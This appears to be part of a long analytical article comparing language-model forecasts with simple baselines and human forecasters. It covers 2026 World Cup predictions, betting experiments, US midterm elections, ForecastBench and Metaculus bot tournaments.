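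All four models gave the same most likely outcome in 92% of matches, and their probabilities correlated with the market's at 0.97 to 0.99. When they disagreed, the odds were always nearly even, and one model, usually Gemini, differed from the other three. Claude mentioned the market in every forecast and ChatGPT in 92% of them, but Gemini in only 12%. Gemini's probabilities were still close to the market's, so it may have read the odds without mentioning them, or it may have reached similar numbers from the same public information about form and players.

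### Exact scores and the champion

Exact scores are harder to predict, and simple rules do surprisingly well. The six models in *WorldCup Arena* predicted the exact score in 13.5% of matches on average. Predicting the most common score every time would also have been right in 13.5% of matches, although nobody could be sure before the tournament which score that would be. The models chose 2–1 for 28% of their predictions. They correctly predicted whether the total number of goals would be odd or even 49.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a coin flip.

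Varghese and colleagues included a fixed rule based only on how common each score is in football generally. Its first choice was exactly right in 8 of 56 matches, compared with 7 for the statistics role, 7 for the news role, 5 for the combined forecast and 11 for the bookmakers' odds. The models did better when they could name three scores. The news role's three included the right score in 23 matches, the same number as for the odds, compared with 14 for the fixed rule. The fixed rule also earned only 0.61 points a match on the main measure, well below the models. The models' forecasts evidently contained useful information about the teams, but it barely helped in choosing a single score.

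The fixed rule ignored who was playing. A simulation based on ratings takes more work, but it still uses only past results. Rezaei and Samadi stopped collecting data on 1 June, ten days before the opening match, and simulated the whole tournament 5,000 times from the teams' Elo histories. Spain won 16.5% of the simulated tournaments, Argentina 16.0%, France 14.0% and Brazil 6.8%. Spain won the actual tournament, beating Argentina in the final.

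Eight of the 29 language models chose Spain, with some models counted more than once. These were one of the ten assistants in *AI World Cup 2026*, three of the six models in *WorldCup Arena* and four of the 13 systems tested by Wang and colleagues. The other assistants in *AI World Cup 2026* chose Brazil (four), France (three) and Argentina (two). All 13 systems tested by Wang and colleagues picked France, Spain, Brazil and Argentina as the semi-finalists, the same four teams that reached the semi-finals most often in the Elo simulation. In the real tournament, England took Brazil's place.

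The simulation's success is weak evidence, because it gave Spain only a 16.5% chance of winning, barely more than Argentina. The model behind it may also be worse than it looks. In tests on the 2018 and 2022 World Cups, it predicted 69% of results correctly, against 51% to 55% for the simpler models, apparently just from adding a few months of earlier ratings. A jump that large is hard to believe, and later results may have leaked into the test. But the simulation shows that someone with a ratings table could have made Spain the favourite before the tournament.

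Predictions of the knockout stage largely decided the ranking in *AI World Cup 2026*. GPT-5.5 Thinking, the only assistant to pick Spain, finished first with 744 points. It got just 42 of the 72 group results right but scored the most knockout points of the ten assistants. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got the most group results right, finished sixth. An early mistake in a predicted bracket can spoil several later predictions, so a ranking that depends so heavily on one tournament's knockout stage is partly luck.

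### Betting against the bookmaker

To make money, a bettor has to forecast better than the market by enough to cover the bookmaker's margin. In Canada's match, a bet at 1.83 breaks even if Canada wins 54.5% of the time, and the market's forecast was 52.8%. One of the four models that Ding and colleagues tested put Canada's chance at 55% and bet $35 of a possible $100. The bet had an expected profit of less than 1 cent per dollar under the model's forecast and an expected loss of about 3 cents under the market's. The match was a draw, so the bet lost.

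The Kelly criterion, a formula for choosing the size of a bet, shows how thin this edge was. If a bet pays d dollars for each dollar staked and wins with probability p, the share of the bettor's money that makes it grow fastest in the long run is

(p × d − 1) ÷ (d − 1)

With p at 0.55 and d at 1.833, this comes to 1%. At the market's probability it is negative, which means not betting.

Ding and colleagues let each model choose whether to bet, on which outcome and how much, up to a virtual $100 a match. They compared the results with a rule that puts $100 on the favourite in every match.

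| Bettor | Bets against the market's favourite | Total staked | Profit or loss | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58% | $1,519 | −$275 | −18.1% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | $1,471 | +$118 | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | $8,660 | +$322 | +3.7% |
| Grok | 5% | $6,305 | +$650 | +10.3% |
| $100 on the favourite in every match | 0% | $10,400 | +$1,041 | +10.0% |

The models' forecasts were almost the same, so the differences in their results come from how they bet. Claude mentioned the odds in every forecast, then bet against the favourite more often than with it. It also tended to bet more when it was less confident, and it was the only model to lose money overall. Betting against the favourite lost money for Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Grok made a profit on its bets against the favourite, but it made only five, too few to draw a conclusion from.

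The favourite-wins rule made more money than any model, but a bettor should not expect to earn 10% from it regularly. Favourites did unusually well in this tournament. Those with about a 48% chance according to the odds won 62% of the time, and those with about a 62% chance won 78%. If favourites won at their usual rate, a bettor who backed all of them would slowly lose money because of the bookmaker's margin of about 5%. If Ding and colleagues counted some extra-time wins as ordinary wins, the rule's profit is also too high, since real bets of this type settle on the 90-minute score.

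A whole league season gives a bettor more chances to find mistakes in the odds and more time to learn from losses. *KellyBench* (2026) simulated the 2023–24 English Premier League season and asked AI agents to grow their money as much as possible. Each agent could build statistical models, look for odds that seemed too generous and change its strategy along the way. Each run involved between 500 and 1,000 tool calls, such as running a piece of code.

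Every model lost money on average over five runs, and the models failed to adapt when their strategies were not working. The relevant baseline is placing no bets, which is even simpler than backing the favourite and would have left more money than the average run of any model. The season had ended about two years before the test, so the models might have remembered some results from their training, but if so, this was not enough to make a profit on average.

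## Do language models beat incumbency, base rates and "no change" on elections and geopolitical questions?

Elections are usually easier to predict than football matches, where favourites often draw or lose. Nearly every member of the US House of Representatives who seeks re-election wins, so a forecaster who knows only who holds each seat will be right in most races. Questions about wars, treaties and bankruptcies are similar because the event in question usually does not happen.

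### Three ways to call an election

The crudest rule is to predict that the incumbent, the current officeholder, will win. This is the no-change rule applied to a seat. It doesn't apply when the incumbent retires, but a forecaster can then predict that the incumbent's party will keep the seat.

A second rule picks whoever leads in the latest polls. It works only where someone has polled the race, and most House districts get few or no polls.

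The third rule takes the last result in each district and adds the national swing. Suppose a Republican won a district by 8 points last time, and national polls show that the gap between the parties has since moved 12 points towards the Democrats. The rule predicts that the Democrat will win by 4. It assumes that every district moves by the same amount, which is never quite true. But unlike the incumbent rule, it can predict that a seat will change hands.

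Brookings' *Congressional Elections* (2026) shows how well the incumbent rule has predicted House elections since 1946. In 2024, 387 members sought reelection and 371 won. Four lost their primaries and 11 lost in November. At least 90% of members seeking reelection won in 31 of the 40 elections from 1946 to 2024. Predicting that each seat will stay with the same party works about as well. That prediction was right about 93% of the time from 1954 to 2024, when an average of 29 of the 435 seats changed party at each election.

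| Election | House members seeking another term who won it | House seats that stayed with the same party |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 98.3% | 95.9% |
| 2010 | 85.4% | 84.1% |
| 2018 | 91.0% | 89.9% |
| 2024 | 95.9% | 97.0% |
| 2026 | about 87% | about 90% |

The 2026 row is an estimate. The Green Papers' *119th Congress (2025-2027)* lists 61 members not seeking another term, two vacant seats and 11 members who had lost primaries, which leaves about 361 incumbents on the November ballot. ABC News' *110 House members and 19 senators will not return to their seats* (2026) reports that 37 of those incumbents lost. The last column is based on CBS News' *Democrats have now flipped over 40 House seats* (2026).

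A model that correctly called 96% of the 435 House races in 2024 would have done slightly worse than the party rule.

Probability forecasts have the same problem. A forecaster who gave every party a 93% chance of keeping each of its seats in both years would have had a Brier score of about 0.03 in 2024 and about 0.10 in 2026. The 2026 score is worse only because more seats changed hands.

The incumbent rule's mistakes also fall mostly on one party. In 2010, 52 of the 54 defeated incumbents whose seats changed party were Democrats, and in 2018 all 30 were Republicans. In 2026 all 37 incumbents who lost in November belonged to the Republican caucus, apart from any Democrats who lost to other Democrats. Each time, it was the president's party. A forecaster who misjudges the national mood will therefore get dozens of races wrong at once, so the 435 races amount to far fewer than 435 separate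 tests.

The Senate is less predictable. Every senator who sought re-election in 2022 won, but only 55% did in 1980. 2026 was the worst year for incumbents since then, as eight of the 24 senators who ran again lost, two in primaries and six in November.

### Who would control Congress in 2026?

The no-change rule was wrong about both chambers of Congress in November 2026, when Republicans lost control of the House and the Senate. This was only the third time in 50 years that a party had lost both at once, according to *Voters were sick of incumbents* (Gioino, 2026).

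From that record, a forecaster might have put the chance at 8%, because a party lost both chambers in two of the 24 elections from 1978 to 2024. But this count mixes presidential years with midterms, and includes years in which no party had both chambers to lose. A better set of past cases is the president's party in midterms. Republicans won 220 House seats in 2024 and needed 218 for a majority, so they would lose the House if they lost three seats. In the Brookings figures, the president's party lost at least three House seats in 18 of the 20 midterms from 1946 to 2022. In 10 of those 18, it also lost at least four Senate seats, the number that would lose Republicans the Senate. This method therefore puts the chance of losing both chambers at 10 in 20, or 50%.

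*FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) gives the final probabilities from several statistical models and two prediction markets. The first two rows below show the simple rules, calculated from the counts above.

| Forecast | Chance that Democrats win the House | Brier score | Chance that Democrats win the Senate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
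| No change, stated with certainty | 0% | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| Midterm base rate since 1946 | 90% | 0.010 | 50% | 0.250 |
| Decision Desk HQ | 84% | 0.026 | | 0.13 to 0.23 |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 0.003 | 76% | 0.056 |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 0.0016 | 82% | 0.032 |
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 0.0003 | 79% | 0.043 |

For the House, a rule that anyone could have applied two years ahead did better than Decision Desk HQ's model and came close to all the others. For the Senate, the rule did no better than a coin flip, and the polls and markets were much more useful. Senate control depends on which third of the seats is up for election, and the average midterm result doesn't reflect that.

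These are two outcomes of one election. Morris, whose own site produced the FiftyPlusOne model, reports that the model beat the prediction market Kalshi on all 95 days from 1 August. Since Democrats won, this only means that each day the model gave a Democratic win a higher probability than Kalshi did. All 95 comparisons are scored against the same result, so they are not independent tests.

The political scientists in a special issue of the journal *PS* also all predicted that Democrats would take the House, but most expected a narrow Republican victory in the Senate, according to *Forecasting the 2026 US Midterms* (Scott, 2026). A *New York Times* analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that markets outperformed poll-based forecasts only near the end of the race, as the polls became stale.

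Individual Senate races leave more room for skill. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the two on 16 races, using probabilities from the day before the vote. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, where lower is better. Good Judgment was scoring its own forecasters, and much of the difference comes from a few states. In Iowa, the superforecasters gave the winning Democrat a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%.

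Good Judgment doesn't report how a simple rule would have scored. Democrats gained nine Senate seats in all. If all nine were among the 16 races, a rule predicting that each party would keep its seat would have been right in only seven. The same rule missed only one Senate race in 2022.

### Language models on elections

None of the forecasts above came from a language model. The closest thing to a test of language models on the midterms is informal. In *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, Wheeler (2026) asked ten chatbots, including Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, who would win the House and the Senate. After he told them to read the polls, the betting markets and his own election model, all ten predicted that Democrats would win both chambers. Without that material, six of the ten predicted that Republicans would keep the Senate.

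All ten open-book answers were right, but so was the market's favourite in both chambers on the eve of the election, and a chatbot that had read the markets could have repeated it. Six of the ten closed-book answers agreed with the no-change rule on the Senate, perhaps because the models' training data ended when Republicans still looked safe. Wheeler asked for a winner, not a probability, so we can't tell whether the six would have rated the race as close. A 55% chance of a Republican Senate would have been a reasonable forecast without any polls.

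No published study appears to compare language models with the incumbent rule race by race, in the midterms or any other election. Researchers have tested models on elections in other ways, but most of these tests provide little evidence about forecasting skill.

One approach is to have a model simulate voters. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) did this for the 2021 Czech parliamentary election, using the characteristics of real members of a survey panel. It reports that the GPT-4o models' estimates of party vote shares were about as far from the result as the late polls from three Czech agencies. This was a backtest, so the models could have seen the result in training, and the researchers also asked them directly about the election to measure how much they already knew. Even if that knowledge didn't help, the models only roughly matched the simple rule of copying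 the latest poll. The comparison leaves out another simple forecast, each party's share at the previous election.

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) reports that many models refused to say who would win the presidency, presumably because of their safety training. The researchers instead asked models to predict exit poll answers for different groups of voters, then worked out the implied support for each candidate. Suppose a model predicts that 20% of Harris voters, 60% of Trump voters and 40% of all voters will name the economy as their main concern. Those figures are consistent only if the two candidates have equal support. Many models gave answers that no mixture of voters could produce, so the researchers had to force the shares to be positive and sum to one. The method estimates each candidate's vote share but not the probability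 of winning, so its results can't be scored against a simple rule's probability.

The Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with about fifty questions a season, includes a few on elections, such as who would win in Nepal. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that an AI system from the company Preseen finished third in the spring of 2026, but gives no separate score for the election questions and no score for a simple rule. With so few election questions, a separate score would mostly reflect luck.

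Bright Line Watch is a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists probabilities for political events from three AI forecasting systems, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, and from Metaculus users. For six of the events, it also gives the median forecast from a survey of experts and a version corrected for the experts' pessimism.

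This is a list of forecasts, with no accuracy scores and no simple rule as a benchmark. The forecasts would also be hard to compare fairly because they were made at different times. Mantic's date from 16 June, the experts' deadline was 27 July, and the Metaculus figures date from 11 August, so Metaculus users had eight more weeks of news than Mantic. A no-change forecast would be easy to add, since it needs only the state of affairs for each event on 16 June and a record of how often such things have changed before.

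### How many questions resolve Yes?

For questions with a deadline, the simplest no-change forecast is to answer No every time. Doing this with complete certainty gives a Brier score equal to the share of questions that resolve Yes, so it beats always saying 50% only if fewer than a quarter of the questions resolve Yes. Using the Yes share as the forecast for every question never does worse than either.

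The share of questions that resolve Yes is therefore one of the most useful facts about a question set, but it is hard to find. In one case it follows from the design. Half of the original 1,000 questions in *ForecastBench* were pairs of ordinary questions, and Karger and colleagues asked for the probability of each possible combination: both happen, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. Exactly one of the four must come true, so 25% of these forecasts resolve Yes. Always saying No scores 0.25 on them, the same as always saying 50%. Karger and colleagues describe 0.25 as the score of an uninformed forecast, but always saying 25% on the combination questions scores 0.188, which is a quarter better and requires no knowledge of the events.

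A base-rate forecast scored 0.216 on Li and colleagues' Polymarket questions, which means that either 32% or 68% of them resolved Yes, almost certainly 32%. Although "most things don't happen" is good advice, always saying No would have scored about 0.32 on this set, much worse than a constant 50%.

The share of questions that resolve Yes depends on who writes them and when. A platform that draws its questions from the news will include many events that are already likely. A question generated from a dataset about whether a temperature will be higher next week than today is close to an even bet in most weeks.

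### GPT-4 against a constant 50%

The first well-known test of a modern language model in a live tournament used a 50% forecast on every question as its baseline. Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, entered GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, in a Metaculus contest that ran from July to October 2023 and had 843 human participants. They tested it on the 23 of the contest's 51 questions that had yes/no answers, on subjects such as a strike by American car workers, the Black Sea grain deal and the return to power of Niger's deposed president.

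Schoenegger and Park gave GPT-4 each question with its background and resolution rules, and told it to act as a superforecaster. They also told it to consider comparison classes, base rates and past events, so the prompt already asked for the simple rules. GPT-4 forecast each question once, without updating. For a fair comparison, they used the crowd's median forecast from the end of the same day, when a typical question had 37 forecasters.

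GPT-4's Brier score was 0.20, and the human crowd's was 0.07. GPT-4's score was not significantly different from the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would get (p = 0.23). This is weak evidence for the common summary of the paper, that GPT-4 was no better than a coin, because with 23 questions and scores this variable, GPT-4 would have needed a score of about 0.17 for the difference to be significant. GPT-4 was on the right side of 50% on 16 questions, which suggests a little skill but is also quite compatible with none. The crowd was on the right side on 22.

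Schoenegger and Park did not score a base-rate rule. If six or fewer of the 23 questions resolved Yes, always forecasting that share would have beaten GPT-4. The crowd, however, beat every possible constant forecast. A constant forecast could match the crowd's score of 0.07 only if at most one question resolved Yes or at most one resolved No. At least two resolved Yes (the car workers struck and India's Chandrayaan-3 landed on the moon), and at least two resolved No (nobody revived the grain deal and Niger's president did not return).

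Later models did better. Karger and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which the combined forecasts of 12 models rivalled those of a human crowd, though again on a small number of questions. In the first round of *ForecastBench* that year, the best models were about as accurate as the median member of the public. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that, by that summer, a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus was 0.26 points a question behind the site's Pros, a gap that chance could easily explain. All of these results compare models with people, not with a simple rule.

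### Asking a model for the base rate

If models neglect base rates, telling them to start from one should help. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this instruction and many others in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They gave 100 questions from the *ForecastBench* set of 8 December 2024, all due to resolve that month, to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. The control prompt asked only for a probability, and each of the other 37 added or changed something, such as advice to think step by step, the offer of a tip or a warning about overconfidence.

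The "Base Rate First" prompt, which told the model to start from how often similar events had happened in the past and adjust from there, improved the Brier score by 0.011. A prompt about frequencies improved it most, by 0.014. Neither gain was statistically significant, and both were about 5% of the models' error. Two prompts made the forecasts significantly worse, by about 0.03, including one that asked for Bayesian reasoning, the formal method of adjusting a base rate in light of evidence. In a second experiment with combined prompts and two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, again no prompt reliably helped.

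The two base-rate prompts also produced the lowest average forecasts of the 38, at 42.7% and 42.8%, compared with 45.3% for the control. So the instruction pushed the models towards No by only about 2.5 percentage points.

Those averages look high for a set that included questions like whether Ukraine would regain Crimea before the end of 2024, whether X would declare bankruptcy that year and whether a vaccine for a certain bacterial infection would exist within a week. None of those things happened. But the set also included questions about share prices and temperatures, where 50% is often sensible, and the models' forecasts were closer to 50% on those. To judge whether the models leaned towards Yes overall, we would need to know how many of the 100 questions resolved Yes, which Schoenegger and colleagues do not state with their results.

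If 30% of the questions resolved Yes and such a lean raised the average forecast to 45%, the forecasts were 15 points too high on average. Subtracting 15 points from every forecast would then have improved the Brier score by 0.15², or 0.0225, ignoring the few forecasts that would have fallen below zero. That is a larger improvement than any of the 37 prompts achieved. A researcher can make this correction without querying the model again, provided the Yes share of earlier questions is a good guide to the next set.

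The same missing number decides whether these models beat the base rate at all. A base-rate forecast scores b(1 − b), so it matches a forecaster whose score is S when b, the share of Yes answers, is ½ − √(¼ − S). If fewer questions than that resolve Yes, the rule does better than the forecaster. (The same is true at the other end, if as few resolve No.)

| Forecaster | Questions | Brier score | Yes share at which the base-rate rule ties |
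|---|---|---|---|
| Human crowd | 23 in 2023 | 0.07 | 8% |
| GPT-4 | 23 in 2023 | 0.20 | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 in December 2024 | 0.208 | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100 in December 2024 | 0.214 | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 100 in December 2024 | 0.215 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100 in December 2024 | 0.227 | 35% |

If the 2024 questions resolved Yes as often as Li and colleagues' Polymarket questions did, all four models would have scored within about 0.01 of a forecaster who said 32% every time. That forecaster would need to know the overall share of Yes outcomes in hindsight, but nothing about the individual questions. These models are two years old and had no access to news, so the table describes past performance and can't be used to judge a current model with web search.

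### Putting the rule in the prompt

Metaculus runs its own bots to compare models. In spring 2026 it ran 65, each pairing a model with news summaries, on questions such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. Metaculus has used much the same prompt since 2024 and has published the version for yes/no questions. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, a scenario that leads to No and a scenario that leads to Yes. The prompt then includes a reminder that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly.

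This is the no-change rule, written into the instructions, so it is unclear what the bots' scores measure. If a bot gives an event a 4% chance because nothing has happened yet and three weeks remain, and the event doesn't happen, the credit might belong to the model or to whoever wrote the prompt.

All 65 bots had the same instruction, but their scores differed. On a scale where zero is roughly the average bot, the one using GPT-5.1 scored 11.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.2 to 15.5, so something about the model evidently matters as well. But the comparison can't show how much of the average bot's accuracy comes from the rule, since every bot had it. To measure that, Metaculus would need an entrant that only applied the rule, and a second version of each bot without that sentence in the prompt.

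Applying the rule also takes some ability. A model has to find out the current situation, which may mean reading a lot of news, and check whether it already fits the question's wording. It then has to turn "probably no change" into a probability that suits the time left. If events of some kind happen in about 2% of months, the forecast should be about 6% for the next three months and about 1% for the next two weeks. A model that always answered 10% would be applying the rule badly. People learn the rule too. For example, the Good Judgment Project taught its volunteers to look for comparable past cases, and their forecasts were still considered their own.

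A bot that only applies the no-change rule will tie with that baseline and get a skill score of zero, whether it learned the rule from a prompt, from its training or by working it out. A bot should get credit for any accuracy it adds beyond the rule.

A language model can improve on the base-rate rule mainly on the few questions where something does change. When 10 of 100 questions resolve Yes, those 10 account for nine tenths of the rule's score of 0.09. A model that gives them 40% and the rest 10% scores 0.045, half the rule's score. If it also gives 40% to 20 of the No questions by mistake, it scores 0.075, which is still better than the rule. A model can therefore wrongly suspect change twice as often as it rightly does and still beat the rule, as long as it suspects the right questions and isn't too confident about them. In November 2026, a forecaster who had put extra weight on the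 status quo in the Senate would have needed to suspect change in this way, and the polls gave reason to.

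## Have language models caught up with skilled human forecasters?

Most claims about how well language models forecast rest on comparisons with people. Since 2024, two organisations have compared models with the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute tests models against superforecasters on ForecastBench, and Metaculus tests them against its Pros in a tournament series now called FutureEval. The humans clearly led in both comparisons until 2025. By summer 2026 they were still slightly ahead, but by margins small enough to be chance.

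### How ForecastBench compares people and models

Every two weeks ForecastBench adds 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the dataset questions use records of protests and violence, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia. The market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In the round of 28 September 2025, one dataset question asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record in the 400-metre individual medley a month later, and one market question asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

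Each dataset question includes the current value, such as the name of the present record holder, so the models can apply the no-change rule without looking anything up. The two question types count equally in the overall score.

The institute publishes two rankings. The Baseline ranking covers ordinary models with a fixed prompt and no tools. The Tournament ranking allows web search, extra training and combinations of models. Tournament entrants also receive the market price, which some models copy.

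Superforecasters have taken part only once, in July 2024. Karger and colleagues found them more accurate than the best model on a sample of 200 questions (p = 0.01). Newer models have answered different questions, and easy questions would give any model a good score, so the institute adjusts every score for difficulty. The difficulty of a market question is the squared error of the market price. If the price was 90% and the event happened, the market's squared error was 0.01. A forecaster who said 80% had a squared error of 0.04, which is 0.03 worse than the market.

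Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute fits a statistical model to all the scores at once:

score of forecaster i on question j = aᵢ + dⱼ + chance

Here a is the forecaster's usual error and d is how hard the question was for everybody. Suppose an old model scored 0.03 worse than the superforecasters on the 2024 questions, and a new model scored 0.02 better than the old one on the 2025 questions. The method puts the new model 0.01 behind the superforecasters, although the new model and the superforecasters never answered the same question. For example, Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of the superforecasters with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is entirely extrapolated through other models.

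This comparison assumes that the old model is as good in 2025 as it was in 2024, which may not be true of a model without access to news. Metaculus (2026) cites a backtest in which models' accuracy on true/false questions fell by about a fifth over four years as their training data aged. If the old model has got worse, the new one looks better against the superforecasters than it should.

### From a clear lead to a statistical tie

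In October 2025 the superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081. GPT-4.5, the best model, had 0.101, and GPT-4, released two years before it, had 0.131. The public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by 0.016 a year and would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028. They contrasted this with the guesses of the statistician Nate Silver, who expected it to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected one or two.

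Some researchers had already claimed, based on backtests, that their systems matched top forecasters. Metaculus reviewed these claims and did not trust them. In one, a system scored 0.0934 on 177 resolved questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd. The researchers had statistically corrected the system's forecasts for poor calibration, but not the crowd's. Without the correction, the system scored 0.0999, behind the crowd. In another, a system called AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 on two resolved ForecastBench rounds, against 0.111 for the superforecasters. Its developers reported that later information had leaked into 1.65% of its search results.

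Superforecasters were still well ahead on live questions in April 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports a Brier Index on market questions of 80.3 for superforecasters and 75.8 for the best AI system. These correspond to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059, so the AI's error was about 50% larger.

The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information on each, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning before making a final forecast. For the first time, a system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions.

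The institute tested whether each system's overall score was compatible with being exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the data cannot rule out equal accuracy, but they don't establish it either. A p-value of 0.14 is also quite likely if the superforecasters are slightly better. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows the table that the institute posted with its announcement, and the superforecasters' median forecast is still in the top row.

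The institute listed most of these problems itself. It wrote that the extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, that the rankings could change as more questions resolve, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

Seventeen entries had also passed the superforecasters on a preliminary ranking, which uses only dataset questions and takes about ten days to produce. The institute's own analysis suggests that these early results are robust, but there is some reason for doubt. Three of the four Google DeepMind models that ranked above the superforecasters in March 2026 had fallen below them by mid-April, as more questions resolved.

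Dataset questions also suit software because, as the institute notes, they involve looking up a lot of data and establishing base rates, which language models do quickly and without getting bored. Good Judgment similarly notes that nobody would hire superforecasters to predict next month's temperature in a city, because meteorological models already do it. A system that beats people on such questions may only be applying the base-rate rule more carefully than a person with hundreds of questions to answer.

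### The dispute over the 2024 sample

Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters' side of the comparison stopped in July 2024 while the AI systems kept improving. The firm has a commercial reason to dispute that AI has caught up, since it sells its superforecasters' forecasts to governments, charities and companies, but some of its objections are strong.

The strongest objection is that the superforecasters worked largely alone, under time pressure, with about eight people forecasting each question. Good Judgment says it normally uses at least 16, who discuss the question and revise their forecasts. In the Good Judgment Project's experiments, working in teams or markets improved accuracy by about 10%. If the same gain applied here, the superforecasters would have scored about 0.073 instead of 0.081. At their estimated rate of progress, the models would need about six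 months to improve by that much.

The lack of updating matters less for the comparison. Superforecasters normally revise their forecasts as news arrives, as Good Judgment says, but the AI systems also submit only one set of forecasts per round. A contest with updates would be closer to how clients use forecasts, but it isn't clear which side it would favour, since software can check the news every hour.

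The age of the sample could also matter because superforecasters now have better tools, including language models. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made their forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. A superforecaster working in 2026 would probably beat the 2024 score, though some of the improvement would come from the AI.

Good Judgment also criticised the questions. Two of the market questions in the July update asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment argues that these are really dataset questions, whereas its clients ask about new situations with little data. Developers also now know what kinds of dataset questions ForecastBench asks and can prepare for them, which the superforecasters could not do in 2024.

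Some superforecasters had raised similar concerns before the parity claim. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey the institute published in February 2026 on when AI would beat the superforecasters' score. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. One respondent pointed out that with new systems entering every two weeks, one would eventually pass the mark by luck. Luck could explain a single system coming first, but it is a less convincing explanation when several developers reach about the same level.

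Another objection is that the benchmark is unfairly hard for a single model such as GPT-4.5. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post complained that it compares one model with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than a typical member's forecast. The objection does not apply to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

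The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, along with new dataset questions and questions that ask for a range of values instead of a yes-or-no answer. By early December it had published no results from that round. Good Judgment had already said that repeating the 2024 design would only produce another comparison that goes out of date. It wants a continuous contest with updates, several types of question and topics chosen by decision-makers.

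### Metaculus bots against Metaculus Pros

Metaculus has avoided the problem of an old human sample by having its Pros forecast new questions in most seasons since July 2024. It reports that in spring 2026, developers and Metaculus itself entered 173 bots, which forecast 297 scored questions. Ten Pros forecast 99 of them. The Pros had three days for each question and could see each other's forecasts and discuss them in comments, so they had some of the teamwork that ForecastBench's superforecasters lacked. The bots forecast during the last 90 minutes, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from them to prevent copying.

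Metaculus forms a bot team by ranking the bots on the questions that the Pros did not answer and taking the top ten. This avoids choosing bots because they got lucky on the questions used for the comparison. For yes/no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

The head-to-head score for each question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability)

where both are the probabilities given to what actually happened. Suppose the bots say 60% and the Pros say 75%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60 ÷ 0.75), or −22. If it does not happen, they score 100 × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25), or +47. Zero means that the teams did equally well.

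| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The interval in the last row is estimated from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports for that season. On yes/no questions, a score of −20 means that the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome was typically about 82% as high as the Pros' probability. A score of −1.25 means it was about 99% as high.

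The bots made no visible progress against the Pros for the first four seasons and then almost closed the gap within a year. The summer score is slightly better than the spring one, but the change could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784). A p-value of 0.935 also does not prove that the bots and the Pros are tied, because with about 100 questions a season, the test would probably not detect a difference of several points in either direction.

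In the spring, the Pros beat the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots were behind on yes/no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02) but ahead on numerical questions (+3.47), such as the average price of petrol in April. A year earlier, they had been far behind on all three types. These differences come from small samples, with only nine multiple-choice questions.

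Individually, the Pros did better than the team scores suggest. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot. In summer only four did, though Pros still took six of the top ten places. Bots seem to gain more from being combined than Pros do, perhaps because the Pros had already read each other's forecasts. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weak bots lowered the score, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

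### The Metaculus Cup

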